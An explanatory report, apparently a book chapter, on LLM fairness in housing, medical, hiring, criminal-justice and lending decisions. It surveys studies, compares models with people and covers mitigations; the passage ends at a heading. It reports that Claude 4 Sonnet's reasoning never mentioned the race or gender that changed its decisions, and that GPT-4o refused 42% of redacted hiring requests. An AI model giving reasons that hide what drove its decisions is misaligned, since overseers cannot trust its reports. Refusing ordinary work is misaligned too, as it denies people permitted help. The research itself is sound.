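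The records covered 471 clients whom outreach workers saw at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The task was to predict the best housing each client would reach by 2021, on four levels: still on the streets; another temporary place, such as a hospital; a shelter or transitional housing; and permanent supportive housing. The table included age, race, sex and earlier placements. The outreach workers also wrote a short note after every meeting, and an LLM summarised each client's notes from before the period to be predicted.

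Because there are four outcomes, Lee and colleagues adapted the true-positive gap. For each level c and group g they calculated

gap = | TPR of level c in group g − TPR of level c among all clients |

where TPR is the share of people who reached that level whom the model correctly placed there. They reported both the mean of these gaps and the largest one.

| Model | Notes | Accuracy | Mean gap | Largest gap |
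|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, 70 billion parameters | No | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, 70 billion parameters | Yes | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |

The fine-tuned LLM was more accurate than a random forest, a conventional model that combines many decision trees, but without the notes its mean gap was the same. Adding the notes cut the gap by more than two-thirds and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. This is the most encouraging result so far for the view that an LLM can be fairer because it uses more information.

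This result comes from very few people, however. Lee and colleagues kept 15% of the clients for testing, or about 71 people, and the LLM with notes was right for roughly five more of them than the random forest was. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, so the test group probably included around 14 women, spread over four housing levels. A few clients could easily account for the fall in the mean gap from 7.1 points to 2.1.

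The results were also sensitive to the prompt. When Lee and colleagues added a cue stressing the client's best placement before 2019, the strongest predictor in the table, accuracy stayed at 68.6% but the largest gap rose from 0.097 to 0.470. They suggest that the cue disrupted a balance the model had learned in fine-tuning and gave more weight to past inequality in housing. An increase that large could also come from a few people at a level that hardly anyone in one group had reached.

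Notes made the untrained LLMs more accurate, but the models still needed examples of what had happened to past clients. The same 70-billion-parameter model, used zero-shot, was right 23.2% of the time without notes and 30.8% with them, far below the random forest. A smaller Llama model improved from 33.1% to 47.0%.

The random forest never received the note summaries, so the comparison does not show that an LLM is the best way to use them. The charity could have turned the notes into columns for a conventional model. It had already done some of this, since the table included yes-or-no entries, taken from the notes, for whether a client had applied for housing, refused services or held important documents. A fair comparison would give both models the same notes and test them on several hundred people.

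The outcome may also suffer from label bias, because landlords and agencies helped to decide who got housing and some may have discriminated. The charity might do some good by using the predictions to find people who needed more help, but using them to decide who was worth helping would repeat any past discrimination.

### When notes carry the writer's prejudice

Lee and colleagues found no sign that the housing notes, which were short and heavily redacted, added bias. Medical notes can contain much more opinion. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a clinician's disrespectful wording changes what an LLM recommends for the patient.

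Clinical experts wrote a neutral case for each of four often stigmatized conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral case "is insisting" on it in the other. Test results and vital signs stayed the same. The researchers made 128 versions of each case with different names, ages, sexes and, for most conditions, races, and gave them to nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

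Each model chose one of four treatment plans. The least responsive plan scored 0, two intermediate plans scored 50 and the fullest scored 100. All nine models tended to choose less treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. One such sentence shifted the results, and more shifted them further. Wording that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment, and the reduction was largest for fibromyalgia patients. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because no laboratory test confirms fibromyalgia, so the models had little evidence besides the patient's word.

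The wording of the notes affected the models' recommendations far more than the patient's stated race, sex or age did. An audit that changed only these details would have found little difference between groups. But if clinicians write stigmatising notes more often about one group, the models will recommend less care for that group. Suppose a model refers 60% of patients with neutral notes to a specialist and 40% of those with stigmatising notes. If 10% of the notes about one group and 30% of those about another are stigmatising, the model will refer 58% of the first group and 54% of the second, even if it doesn't use race.

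The experiment probably overstates how much of the effect is due to prejudice. Some of the paired phrases differ in content as well as tone. One patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral version and "frequently overuses" it in the other, and a careful doctor might treat those two patients differently. The scoring also assumes that more treatment is better, so a patient with knee pain scores highest when the model orders both a scan and a referral to a surgeon. Finally, the cases were invented, and helpful and hostile remarks are harder to separate in real notes.

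Doctors also respond to stigmatising language, so an LLM may be no worse than the person it assists, but it could still spread the harm. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes how a stigmatising term in a patient's record can be copied forward and reach many later clinicians. An LLM that summarises the record can also pass the term on, and *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* warns that AI-written notes may repeat such language, although LLMs can also help to find it.

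A conventional model that uses only blood tests and vital signs would give the same answer whatever the clinician wrote. It loses that protection from bias in the notes if its developers convert them into columns of data. An entry for "refused services" or "non-compliant" records the clinician's judgement but omits the surrounding sentences, which might have explained that the patient had no way of getting to the pharmacy. In that situation, an LLM that reads the full note could be fairer than a conventional model that uses those columns.

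Free text is most likely to help when it adds a relevant fact that somebody can check, such as the dates of the warehouse worker's hospital stay. It is riskier when it mainly records the writer's opinion of someone, especially someone the writer had power over. A bank could compare an LLM's decisions on the same past loans with the letters, with the loan officers' comments, and with neither. If the letters improve accuracy and narrow the gaps between groups while the comments do the opposite, the bank can include only the letters.

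## LLMs compared with human decision-makers

An employer or court that rejects an LLM usually relies on people instead, so a fair assessment has to weigh the LLM's faults against theirs. In field experiments, US employers have favoured applicants with White-sounding names over equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding ones. Most recent LLMs do not show that preference in simulated hiring, but results from simulations are hard to compare with those from field experiments. In the few tests that gave people and LLMs the same task, the LLMs were not clearly fairer, and in one hiring game they segregated groups more than people did.

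### How much employers discriminate

The best-known experiment is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a callback rate of 6.5% for Black-sounding names. The impact ratio is therefore 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

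For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted roughly 25% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names, an average gap of 2.1 percentage points. After adjusting for employer and occupation, the gap is 1.6 points, which is the figure Gao and colleagues quote. The unadjusted contact rates give an impact ratio of about 0.92, so these employers as a whole would pass the four-fifths test.

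The race gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points around that average. A company one standard deviation below the average had a gap of 0.2 points, and a company one standard deviation above it had a gap of 4.0. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

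An LLM with a one-point gap would therefore narrow the gap at some of these companies and widen it at others. An employer cannot tell which would happen without knowing its own gap, and few employers have measured theirs.

### Why a simulated gap is hard to compare with a real one

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points in the fourteen-model audit is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap in the field experiment. But the size of a gap depends on how many applicants the model or employer accepts, so similar gaps don't mean that the model and the employers were equally biased.

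If applicants' scores follow a bell curve and a White-sounding name adds a tenth of a standard deviation, the name changes the decision only for applicants just below the cut-off. An employer that calls back 24% of applicants has many near its cut-off, so this bonus creates a gap of about 3.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%, which puts fewer applicants near the cut-off, so the same bonus creates a gap of only 1.6 points. On these assumptions, a White-sounding name raised scores about twice as much with GPT-3.5-turbo as with the average large employer, even though the observed gaps matched.

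A real callback also depends on events that the simulation omits. A recruiter may fill the vacancy before opening the application, or stop reading after finding ten good candidates. If recruiters read only half the applications, a four-point gap among those they read becomes a two-point gap overall. The audited models read every application, one at a time, and could advance as many as they liked. Some of the companies may also have used screening software, in which case their callback gaps don't reflect human decisions alone.

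A fair comparison has to give people and LLMs the same files and the same question.

### The same thousand defendants

Mallari and colleagues came close to this by comparing how online workers and three LLMs judged 1,000 Florida defendants from the same short descriptions. The LLMs were GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, all from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

In the data, 47.6% of the defendants reoffended. The workers and COMPAS predicted reoffending at about that rate, but all three LLMs predicted it more often. The LLMs overestimated reoffending most for Hispanic defendants, less for white defendants and least for Black defendants. They still predicted reoffending most often for Black defendants, who had the highest actual rate.

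Over-predicting reoffending can do harm without lowering accuracy. Two tools could each make 350 mistakes on the 1,000 defendants. If one predicts that 476 will reoffend, which is the number who did, it wrongly marks 175 people as future offenders and 175 as safe. If the other predicts that 576 will reoffend, it wrongly marks 225 as future offenders and 125 as safe. The two tools are equally accurate, but the second could lead to 50 more people losing their freedom because of a mistake.

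The LLMs gave the same answer as the workers' majority for 83% to 87% of defendants, but agreed with COMPAS on only 60% to 67%. The workers and COMPAS agreed on 69%. The LLMs may have agreed more with the workers because both saw only the same few lines giving the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, while COMPAS uses a questionnaire that neither of them saw. This is a simpler explanation than that the LLMs had learned to judge as people do. A conventional model fitted to those few lines would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

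Mallari and colleagues then added the workers' answers, the COMPAS scores, or both to the prompt, presenting the workers' answers as expert opinions. The LLMs became more accurate for all three racial groups and stopped over-predicting. The COMPAS scores helped more than the workers' answers. With this extra information, the LLMs beat the workers on Hispanic and white defendants, but not on Black defendants.

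This gain is unsurprising, because combining deciders who make different mistakes often improves accuracy. It is a weak argument for replacing anybody, since a court would still have to collect the other judgments. Each human answer in the comparison was the majority view of twenty members of the public, which cancels out many individual errors. A defendant normally faces one judge, and nobody has collected judges' predictions for these defendants.

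### A trial with doctors

A randomised trial tested whether an LLM makes doctors treat patients less equally. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to watch a video of either a white man or a Black woman with chest pain describing the same symptoms. The doctors answered questions about risk and treatment, read recommendations from GPT-4, and could then change their answers.

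After GPT-4's advice, the doctors' accuracy, measured against clinical guidelines, rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The gap between the two patients went from 16 points to 15, so the advice made the doctors more accurate without making them noticeably more or less even-handed.

With about 25 doctors for each patient, the trial could have missed a fairly large change in the gap. All the doctors received the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time. Because the two patients differed in both race and sex, the trial can't show which mattered. It compared doctors with and without GPT-4, and did not test whether GPT-4 alone would be fairer than a doctor.

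### Seventy thousand job interviews

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a much larger sample and real jobs. The researchers worked with a company recruiting customer-service staff in the Philippines and randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire.

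AI-led interviews produced 12% more job offers than human-led ones, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. The retention result suggests that the extra offers did not simply go to weaker candidates. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination about half as often as those interviewed by humans.

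This is encouraging evidence about one stage of hiring. In the transcripts, the AI drew out more job-relevant information, and applicants who can give that information have a better chance of a sound decision. But reports of discrimination measure how applicants felt about the interview, not whether men and women with the same ability got offers at the same rate. Because people made the offers, the experiment also can't show how fairly an LLM would have made them.

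### Stereotypes without biased training data

A decision-maker can also develop stereotypes from its own experience, even if it starts with none. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, showed this with a game psychologists had already used on people. The player recommends workers to the mayor of a fictional city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job comes up and one person from each group applies. The player picks one and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded.

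The jobs fall into four classes. One includes doctors and teachers, for example, and another includes janitors and cashiers. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. Because the groups are invented and equally able, no stereotype about them can be accurate.

#### How choosing what worked creates a stereotype

Suppose a player has no initial opinion of any group and estimates a group's chance of success in a class of jobs as

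(successes + 1) ÷ (hires + 2)

Before any hires, the player estimates every group's chance of success at 1/2. The player happens to choose a Tufa doctor, who succeeds, so the estimate for Tufa doctors rises to 2/3 while the others stay at 1/2. The sensible next choice is another Tufa doctor. If that hire succeeds too, the estimate rises to 3/4, and another group would not look as good until Tufa failures equalled Tufa successes. The first two hires both succeed 81% of the time, so most players who reason this way will soon settle on one group.

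If the first hire had been a Weki who failed, the estimate for Weki doctors would have dropped to 1/3, below the estimate for any untried group. The player would have had no reason to hire another Weki and so would not have discovered that the estimate was far too low. Such an error can last indefinitely, whereas an estimate that is too high gets tested each time the player hires from that group.

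The player also loses nothing by repeating the choice. Tufa doctors succeed 90% of the time, as doctors from any other group would have, so the results never reveal a problem. But the choice harms the Weki who wanted to be doctors. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) had already studied this process in people in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*. They describe repeating a successful choice as locally adaptive, even though it produces a false picture of the groups.

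#### Models segregated the groups more than people did

Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each player sorted the groups into separate classes of work. For each group, let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of its hires that went to the four classes. Then

segregation index = 2 + the average over groups of (p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

A class with no hires adds nothing to the sum in brackets. If every group's hires are spread evenly across the classes, the sum is −2 and the index is 0. If each group's hires are all in one class, the sum is 0 and the index is 2. The last column of the table converts each index into a share. The index would be the same if every group had that share of its hires in one class and the rest spread evenly over the other three.

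| Player | Segregation index | Equivalent share in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Random hiring | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of the most advanced models tested | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random hiring scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, too few for chance to spread them evenly. The models' scores averaged 65% higher than people's. The version published in July 2026 covered 15 models, according to *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026). Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the newest.

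Newer and larger models generally segregated more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's segregation index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on a standard set of questions about stereotypes tended to do worse in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models follow past results more closely, which in this game means acting on coincidences. A bias test made up of separate questions would not detect this behavior.

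The models' job assignments for each group usually varied between runs about as much as people's did. Stereotypes from the training text should have put the same group in the same jobs each time, so this variation suggests that early luck decided the assignments. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered directly, however, its assignments were considerably more alike from run to run, so an existing association with the invented names may explain part of its very high score.

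#### Real differences and fuller files

The models still did poorly when the groups really did differ. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with groups that each had a 90% chance of success in their best class of jobs and 75% in their worst. After 40 rounds, the models correctly named the best group for a class only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. The models had settled too early to find out which group was best, so this time the employer lost out as well.

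The researchers also varied the success rate of hires. When only 10% succeeded, most models kept trying other groups and segregated much less, because no group built up a run of successes. GPT-4o distributed its hires about as evenly as random hiring would. But with more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, its segregation index rose back to 0.82 when it answered directly, about the same as people's in the original game.

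Giving the models more information about each applicant also lowered the index. In a version about settling refugees in Canadian cities, adding age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, and most models came close to assigning refugees at random with respect to group. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. A real CV contains far more than a group label, so the index of 1.39 probably overstates what would happen in ordinary hiring.

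Changing the goal was the most effective remedy. Wu and colleagues offered a bonus of 1 ÷ (1 + n) for each hire, where n was the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of jobs, so the first Tufa doctor earned an extra point and the fourth a quarter of a point. Nearly every model except Gemini then segregated less than random hiring would have, and less than people playing for the same bonus. Asking the models to be fair worked less well. An employer would need to use such a bonus carefully, because it lowers the number of successful hires if the groups differ in something relevant, such as training.

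These results concern tools that learn from their own past decisions. An LLM that assesses each loan file in a fresh conversation has no earlier outcomes to generalise from. The risk arises when an organisation gives the model a memory or keeps adding recent successes to its prompt. Employers also take much longer than the players did to find out whether a hire has worked out. The human players were about 200 online workers, so the study does not show that LLMs segregate more than experienced recruiters.

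### Do LLMs and people agree on what is fair?

When a bank tells an LLM to "assess this applicant fairly", the assessment depends on the model's own standard of fairness. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models' standards with people's by asking both to judge how fair their own share was when four people divide ten items. They used answers from 150 people and gave each model the same 1,500 questions.

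In one example, the player is a pirate who values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. This share is *proportional* because, by the player's own valuation, it is worth at least a quarter of the treasure, or $59. But if the player values another pirate's items at $80, the division is not *envy-free*, because the player would rather have that pirate's share. A weaker standard accepts envy as long as removing a single item from the other pirate's share would end it.

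The models were stricter than people. They usually accepted envy-free and proportional shares but were much less willing to accept shares that met only weaker standards. People distinguished less sharply between the standards. The models were also more self-interested in that they almost never agreed to swaps that helped another player at their own expense, whereas some people did.

The main models tested gave the same answer as the corresponding person between 55% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, matched people most often, while the much more capable GPT-5.6 Terra matched them 61% of the time. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable because people disagree with one another. Models matched people most often on very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with one another. Fine-tuning two models on the human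 answers mainly taught them to repeat the most common answer.

The public's view of fairness is not necessarily right, so a stricter standard is not necessarily worse. Judging whether one's own share of a treasure is acceptable is also very different from deciding someone else's loan. Still, the results give the bank a reason to write down the standard it wants, since the model's output may not match what applicants mean by "fairly".

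### Consistency and fairness

A consistent LLM can still be unfair, because any bias in its standard reaches everyone in the disadvantaged group.

Suppose half of a bank's loan officers approve 60% of applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, A and B. The other half approve 60% of group A but 40% of group B. The average gap is 10 percentage points. If the bank replaces all the officers with an LLM that approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, the gap is still 10 points.

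The difference appears when a refused applicant tries again. If officers' decisions are independent, an applicant from group b who sees two randomly chosen officers has a 75% chance of at least one approval, compared with 84% for an applicant from group a. With an LLM that always gives the same file the same answer, the chances stay at 50% and 60%. The gap between the groups is about the same either way, but a second attempt no longer helps anyone. This harms applicants who were wrongly refused the first time, but it also prevents some applicants whom the bank was right to refuse from being approved on a second attempt.

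If employers all used the same biased model, a Black applicant could also face discrimination at every one of them. In the field experiment, by contrast, the worst discrimination was concentrated in some companies, so a Black applicant who applied widely would reach others that discriminated little.

LLMs are also less consistent than this argument assumes. When Mallari and colleagues attached a photo to each defendant's description, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 changed many of their predictions. A placeholder image that showed nothing about the defendant had much the same effect as a face. A court using such a model could therefore change its decisions unintentionally by changing the format of its files.

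When an LLM behaves consistently, its bias is much easier to measure than a person's. If a loan officer decides on 50 applicants from each of two groups and approves about half, the measured gap in approval rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a true bias of 10 points could not be reliably distinguished from chance. Pooling the decisions of 20 such officers reduces the standard error to 2.2 points, which is enough to detect the bank's average bias but not to identify the officers responsible.

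Published research mostly lacks comparisons of LLMs and people on the same cases, but a bank could make one. It could take past loan files with known outcomes, change the names on some, and have its officers and the LLM decide the same set. Giving each file to several officers would also show how often they disagree, and therefore how much a refusal depends on which officer reviews the file.

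## What an organisation can do without retraining the model

An organisation that rents a model can't change its weights, which is what fine-tuning does, but it controls the model's input and how the answers are used. It can add instructions or examples to the prompt, delete parts of a person's file, or adjust the scores the model returns. If it runs an openly available model on its own computers, it can also edit its internal signals while the model is running. Deleting names stops them from affecting decisions. In fairly realistic hiring prompts, editing internal signals has reduced bias, but instructions, the easiest measure to apply, have been unreliable.

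### Telling the model not to discriminate

In 2023, a sentence or two in the prompt seemed to work well. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, from granting parole to approving a mortgage. Each question described a person in about a paragraph, and the researchers varied only the person's age, race and gender. They compared the model's probability of answering "yes", p, with its probability for a white man of 60, p₀:

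discrimination score = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] − ln[p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. A later version of the same paper reports both positive and negative discrimination across six Claude models.

One of the best instructions was that the law forbade the model to consider protected characteristics, and that it should decide as if they had been removed from the profile. The average discrimination score fell to about 0.15. At that score, if the white man had a 50% chance of a "yes", the other person would have about a 54% chance. The new answers correlated at about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model was still distinguishing between cases. The test could not show whether its decisions had become better or worse, because the invented questions had no correct answers.

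Later tests were less encouraging. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, reused the 70 questions in a project with UWV, the Dutch government agency for employment and social security. They put English and Dutch versions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with several sets of instructions. The most effective set stated rules of equality, gave the model the role of an unbiased expert and laid out steps for reaching a decision. On average it cut the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%, so a gap of 10 points would shrink to about 7. The questions were short templates rather than real UWV cases.

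In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues converted 60 American CVs into the standard Japanese format and put 12 male and 12 female names on each. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. A female name raised the overall score by 0.16 points. An instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the difference by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance.

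The Dutch and Japanese results are compatible, because a 27% cut in the Japanese gap would be about 0.04 points, which is within the confidence interval (from a reduction of 0.07 to an increase of 0.02). The Japanese test also used only one wording, so another wording might work better.

#### Adding a company to the prompt

More seriously, an instruction that works in a simple test can fail in use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real CVs from the information technology sector, with names that signalled race and gender. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. When the prompts contained little other context, the models selected Black and White candidates for interview at nearly equal rates.

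The researchers then added a company's name, location and text about its culture from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's text includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but deleting those phrases left the gaps about the same size.

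Small changes to the task also had large effects. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason in writing before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. An employer could easily add such an instruction after finishing its audit.

Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender signalled by the CV changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

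Instructions like these cost almost nothing and carry little legal risk. But, as *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* observes, they depend on the model's implicit understanding of bias. The organisation can't inspect that understanding, so it has to test the exact prompt it will use.

### Removing names and other cues

Blinding the model to names is more dependable than instructing it to ignore them, because a name it never receives cannot affect its answer. In the Japanese test, redacting names removed nearly all of the advantage for women. That result was almost inevitable, because the male and female versions of each CV differed only in the name and redaction made them identical.

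GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which software had replaced the name with a privacy placeholder, so an employer needs to check that its model accepts redacted files. Blinding also does not remove arbitrary differences in scoring. Even with identical prompts and randomness set to its minimum, 17% of pairs received different scores.

#### What the rest of the CV reveals

Real applicants differ in more than their names. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants with no names. The variants differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders, such as speaking Tamil or volunteering at a mosque. The models tested identified ethnicity with scores from 0.925 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect, and gender nearly as well.

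Deleting the languages line from a CV may not hide the applicant's ethnicity from a model. Tan and colleagues concluded that languages were the main clue to ethnicity, but they removed the other clues first and languages last, so they never measured how much the others revealed alone. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 CVs for jobs in Sydney, all of which listed only English. Open models still identified the intended group about 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. Every model was always right when the clues were explicit, but when they were faint the success rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

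Blinding also leaves the applicant's wording unchanged, which accounted for much of the pay gap that Keita and colleagues found. Colleges can also act as proxies for race. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to anonymous CVs, models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges such as Howard over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

#### Does recognising the group change the decision?

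The evidence is mixed on whether a model that can infer an applicant's ethnicity will use it. Across 18 models, Tan and colleagues found that CVs with Chinese or Caucasian markers tended to rank highest and those with Malay or Indian markers lowest. In head-to-head comparisons with an unmarked CV, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. When the models were asked for a short explanation, the gap was 7.2 points, but the effect varied between models and the increase could be due to chance.

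Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on screening. Average scores for minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so shortlisting rates for those models could not differ between groups.

Both results could be right, because a tiny difference in scores can matter a lot at the top of a list. If 40 versions of a CV score 85 and one scores 86, the average barely moves, but an employer with one interview slot will always choose the version that scored 86. Some of the Singapore markers may also have had a legitimate effect, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in a smaller test where only the stated language differed, the version with the Chinese-associated language won most often in all four models, although none of the job descriptions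 required a particular language.

An employer could delete the activities section from CVs, but it would lose evidence of real skills and hurt applicants whose best evidence is there. Another approach comes from the UWV project, in which Huijzer and Chen had the models summarise each case, used a program to mask words that revealed the person's group, and then asked for a decision on the masked summary. Group differences almost vanished, apart from one age effect in GPT-3.5. Nobody has tested this on full CVs or loan files, where a summary could leave out the detail that matters most.

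If an organisation deletes any details from applications before giving them to the model, it should keep applicants' group labels in a separate file that the model never receives. Without those labels, it can't measure whether the tool still selects one group less often.

### Balanced examples in the prompt

An organisation that has some past cases with known outcomes can put a balanced set of them in the prompt. A set of 16 might contain four people for each combination of two groups and two outcomes, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the examples. The organisation needs group labels for those past cases but not for new applicants, and each request costs more because the prompt is longer.

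However, if one customer in five defaults, a balanced set of examples, in which half defaulted, could lead the model to expect too many defaults. In the tests by Li and colleagues, prompts with chosen examples generally left larger gaps than conventional models did. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) likewise say that fairness instructions and chosen examples work inconsistently, and that when such a prompt fails, the user can improve it only by trial and error.

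### Scoring the model's reasoning

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, left the prompt alone and changed how they combined the answers. They had an LLM reason through each case 32 times. A second, much smaller model, the fairness reward model, then rated every step of the reasoning from 0 (biased) to 1 (fair). The average rating of a chain of reasoning, r, determined how much its answer counted:

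weight ∝ e^(r/τ)

The setting τ controls how heavily the vote favours fair reasoning. In one example about a defendant, a reasoning chain that cited race as a risk factor scored 0.70, and one that treated race as neutral scored 0.93. With τ at 0.2, the neutral chain gets about 3.2 times the weight (e^(0.23/0.2)). If 20 chains like the first ended in "high risk" and 12 like the second ended in "low risk", a simple majority would label the defendant high risk, but the weighted vote would favour low risk by about 38 to 20.

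Hall and colleagues trained the reward model on 255,000 reasoning steps from questions designed to elicit stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini labelled each step biased or unbiased. They then used the reward model on other tasks without further training. On the COMPAS data, it reduced the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% while maintaining accuracy. It also narrowed gaps between men and women in a task that involved identifying people's occupations from short biographies. In the same experiments, instructing the language model to avoid biased reasoning helped in some cases but greatly reduced accuracy.

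The method can only penalise bias that appears in the written reasoning. The 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models that made the decisions sometimes openly cited the defendant's race in their reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in the hiring test mentioned neither race nor gender, so a reward model would probably have rated its biased decisions as fair. The ratings can also be wrong when the bias is visible. In one pair of reasoning chains, one mentioned a stereotype and then set it aside while the other relied on it, yet the reward model gave them almost the same score.

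All these results come from public datasets, and the method requires 32 answers per case instead of one. For now it is better suited to finding crude stereotyping in small models than to certifying a hiring tool.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

If a model gives scores, an organisation can adjust the cut-off for one group without changing the model. In an invented example, an LLM scores 500 loan applicants from each of two groups, and the bank later learns who would have repaid.

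| Score | Group a, would repay | Group a, would default | Group b, would repay | Group b, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 210 | 15 | 120 | 15 |
| 60 to 69 | 70 | 30 | 75 | 40 |
| 50 to 59 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| Below 50 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 300 | 200 |

With a cut-off of 60 for everyone, the bank lends to 280 of the 350 people in group a who would repay (80%) and 195 of the 300 in group b (65%), a true-positive gap of 15 points. Lowering group b's cut-off to 50 adds 45 people who would repay, which raises its rate to 80% and closes the gap.

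| | Cut-off of 60 for both | 60 for group a, 50 for group b | Cut-off of 50 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, a / b | 80% / 65% | 80% / 80% | 89% / 80% |
| Would repay but refused | 175 | 130 | 100 |
| Would default but approved | 100 | 155 | 190 |
| Total errors | 275 | 285 | 290 |

Separate cut-offs cause only 10 extra errors per 1,000 applicants, but they change the kind of error. The bank refuses 45 fewer good customers and lends to 55 more who default. If a default costs as much as five good loans earn, the bank loses the equivalent of the profit on 230 good loans. The change also creates a different gap between the groups, because the bank now lends to 55% of the people in group b who would default, compared with 30% in group a.

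The bank could instead equalise the rates by lowering group a's to 65%. It would have to refuse a random three-quarters of the group a applicants who scored 60 to 69. This would add about 30 errors and help nobody in group b.

#### The legal problem

Under separate cut-offs, the bank lends to an applicant from group b who scored 55 and refuses one from group a with the same score, solely because of their group. If the groups are races or sexes, this fits the definition of disparate treatment, even though the bank was trying to reduce a disparity. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers to use different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds that include race and sex.

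A single lower cut-off avoids this problem because applicants with the same score get the same decision. With a cut-off of 50 for everyone, the gap in the example falls from 15 points to 9, but the bank makes 15 more errors. The bank uses group labels to study past results, not to decide on any applicant. It must still accept more defaults.

#### Adjusting scores without asking for the group

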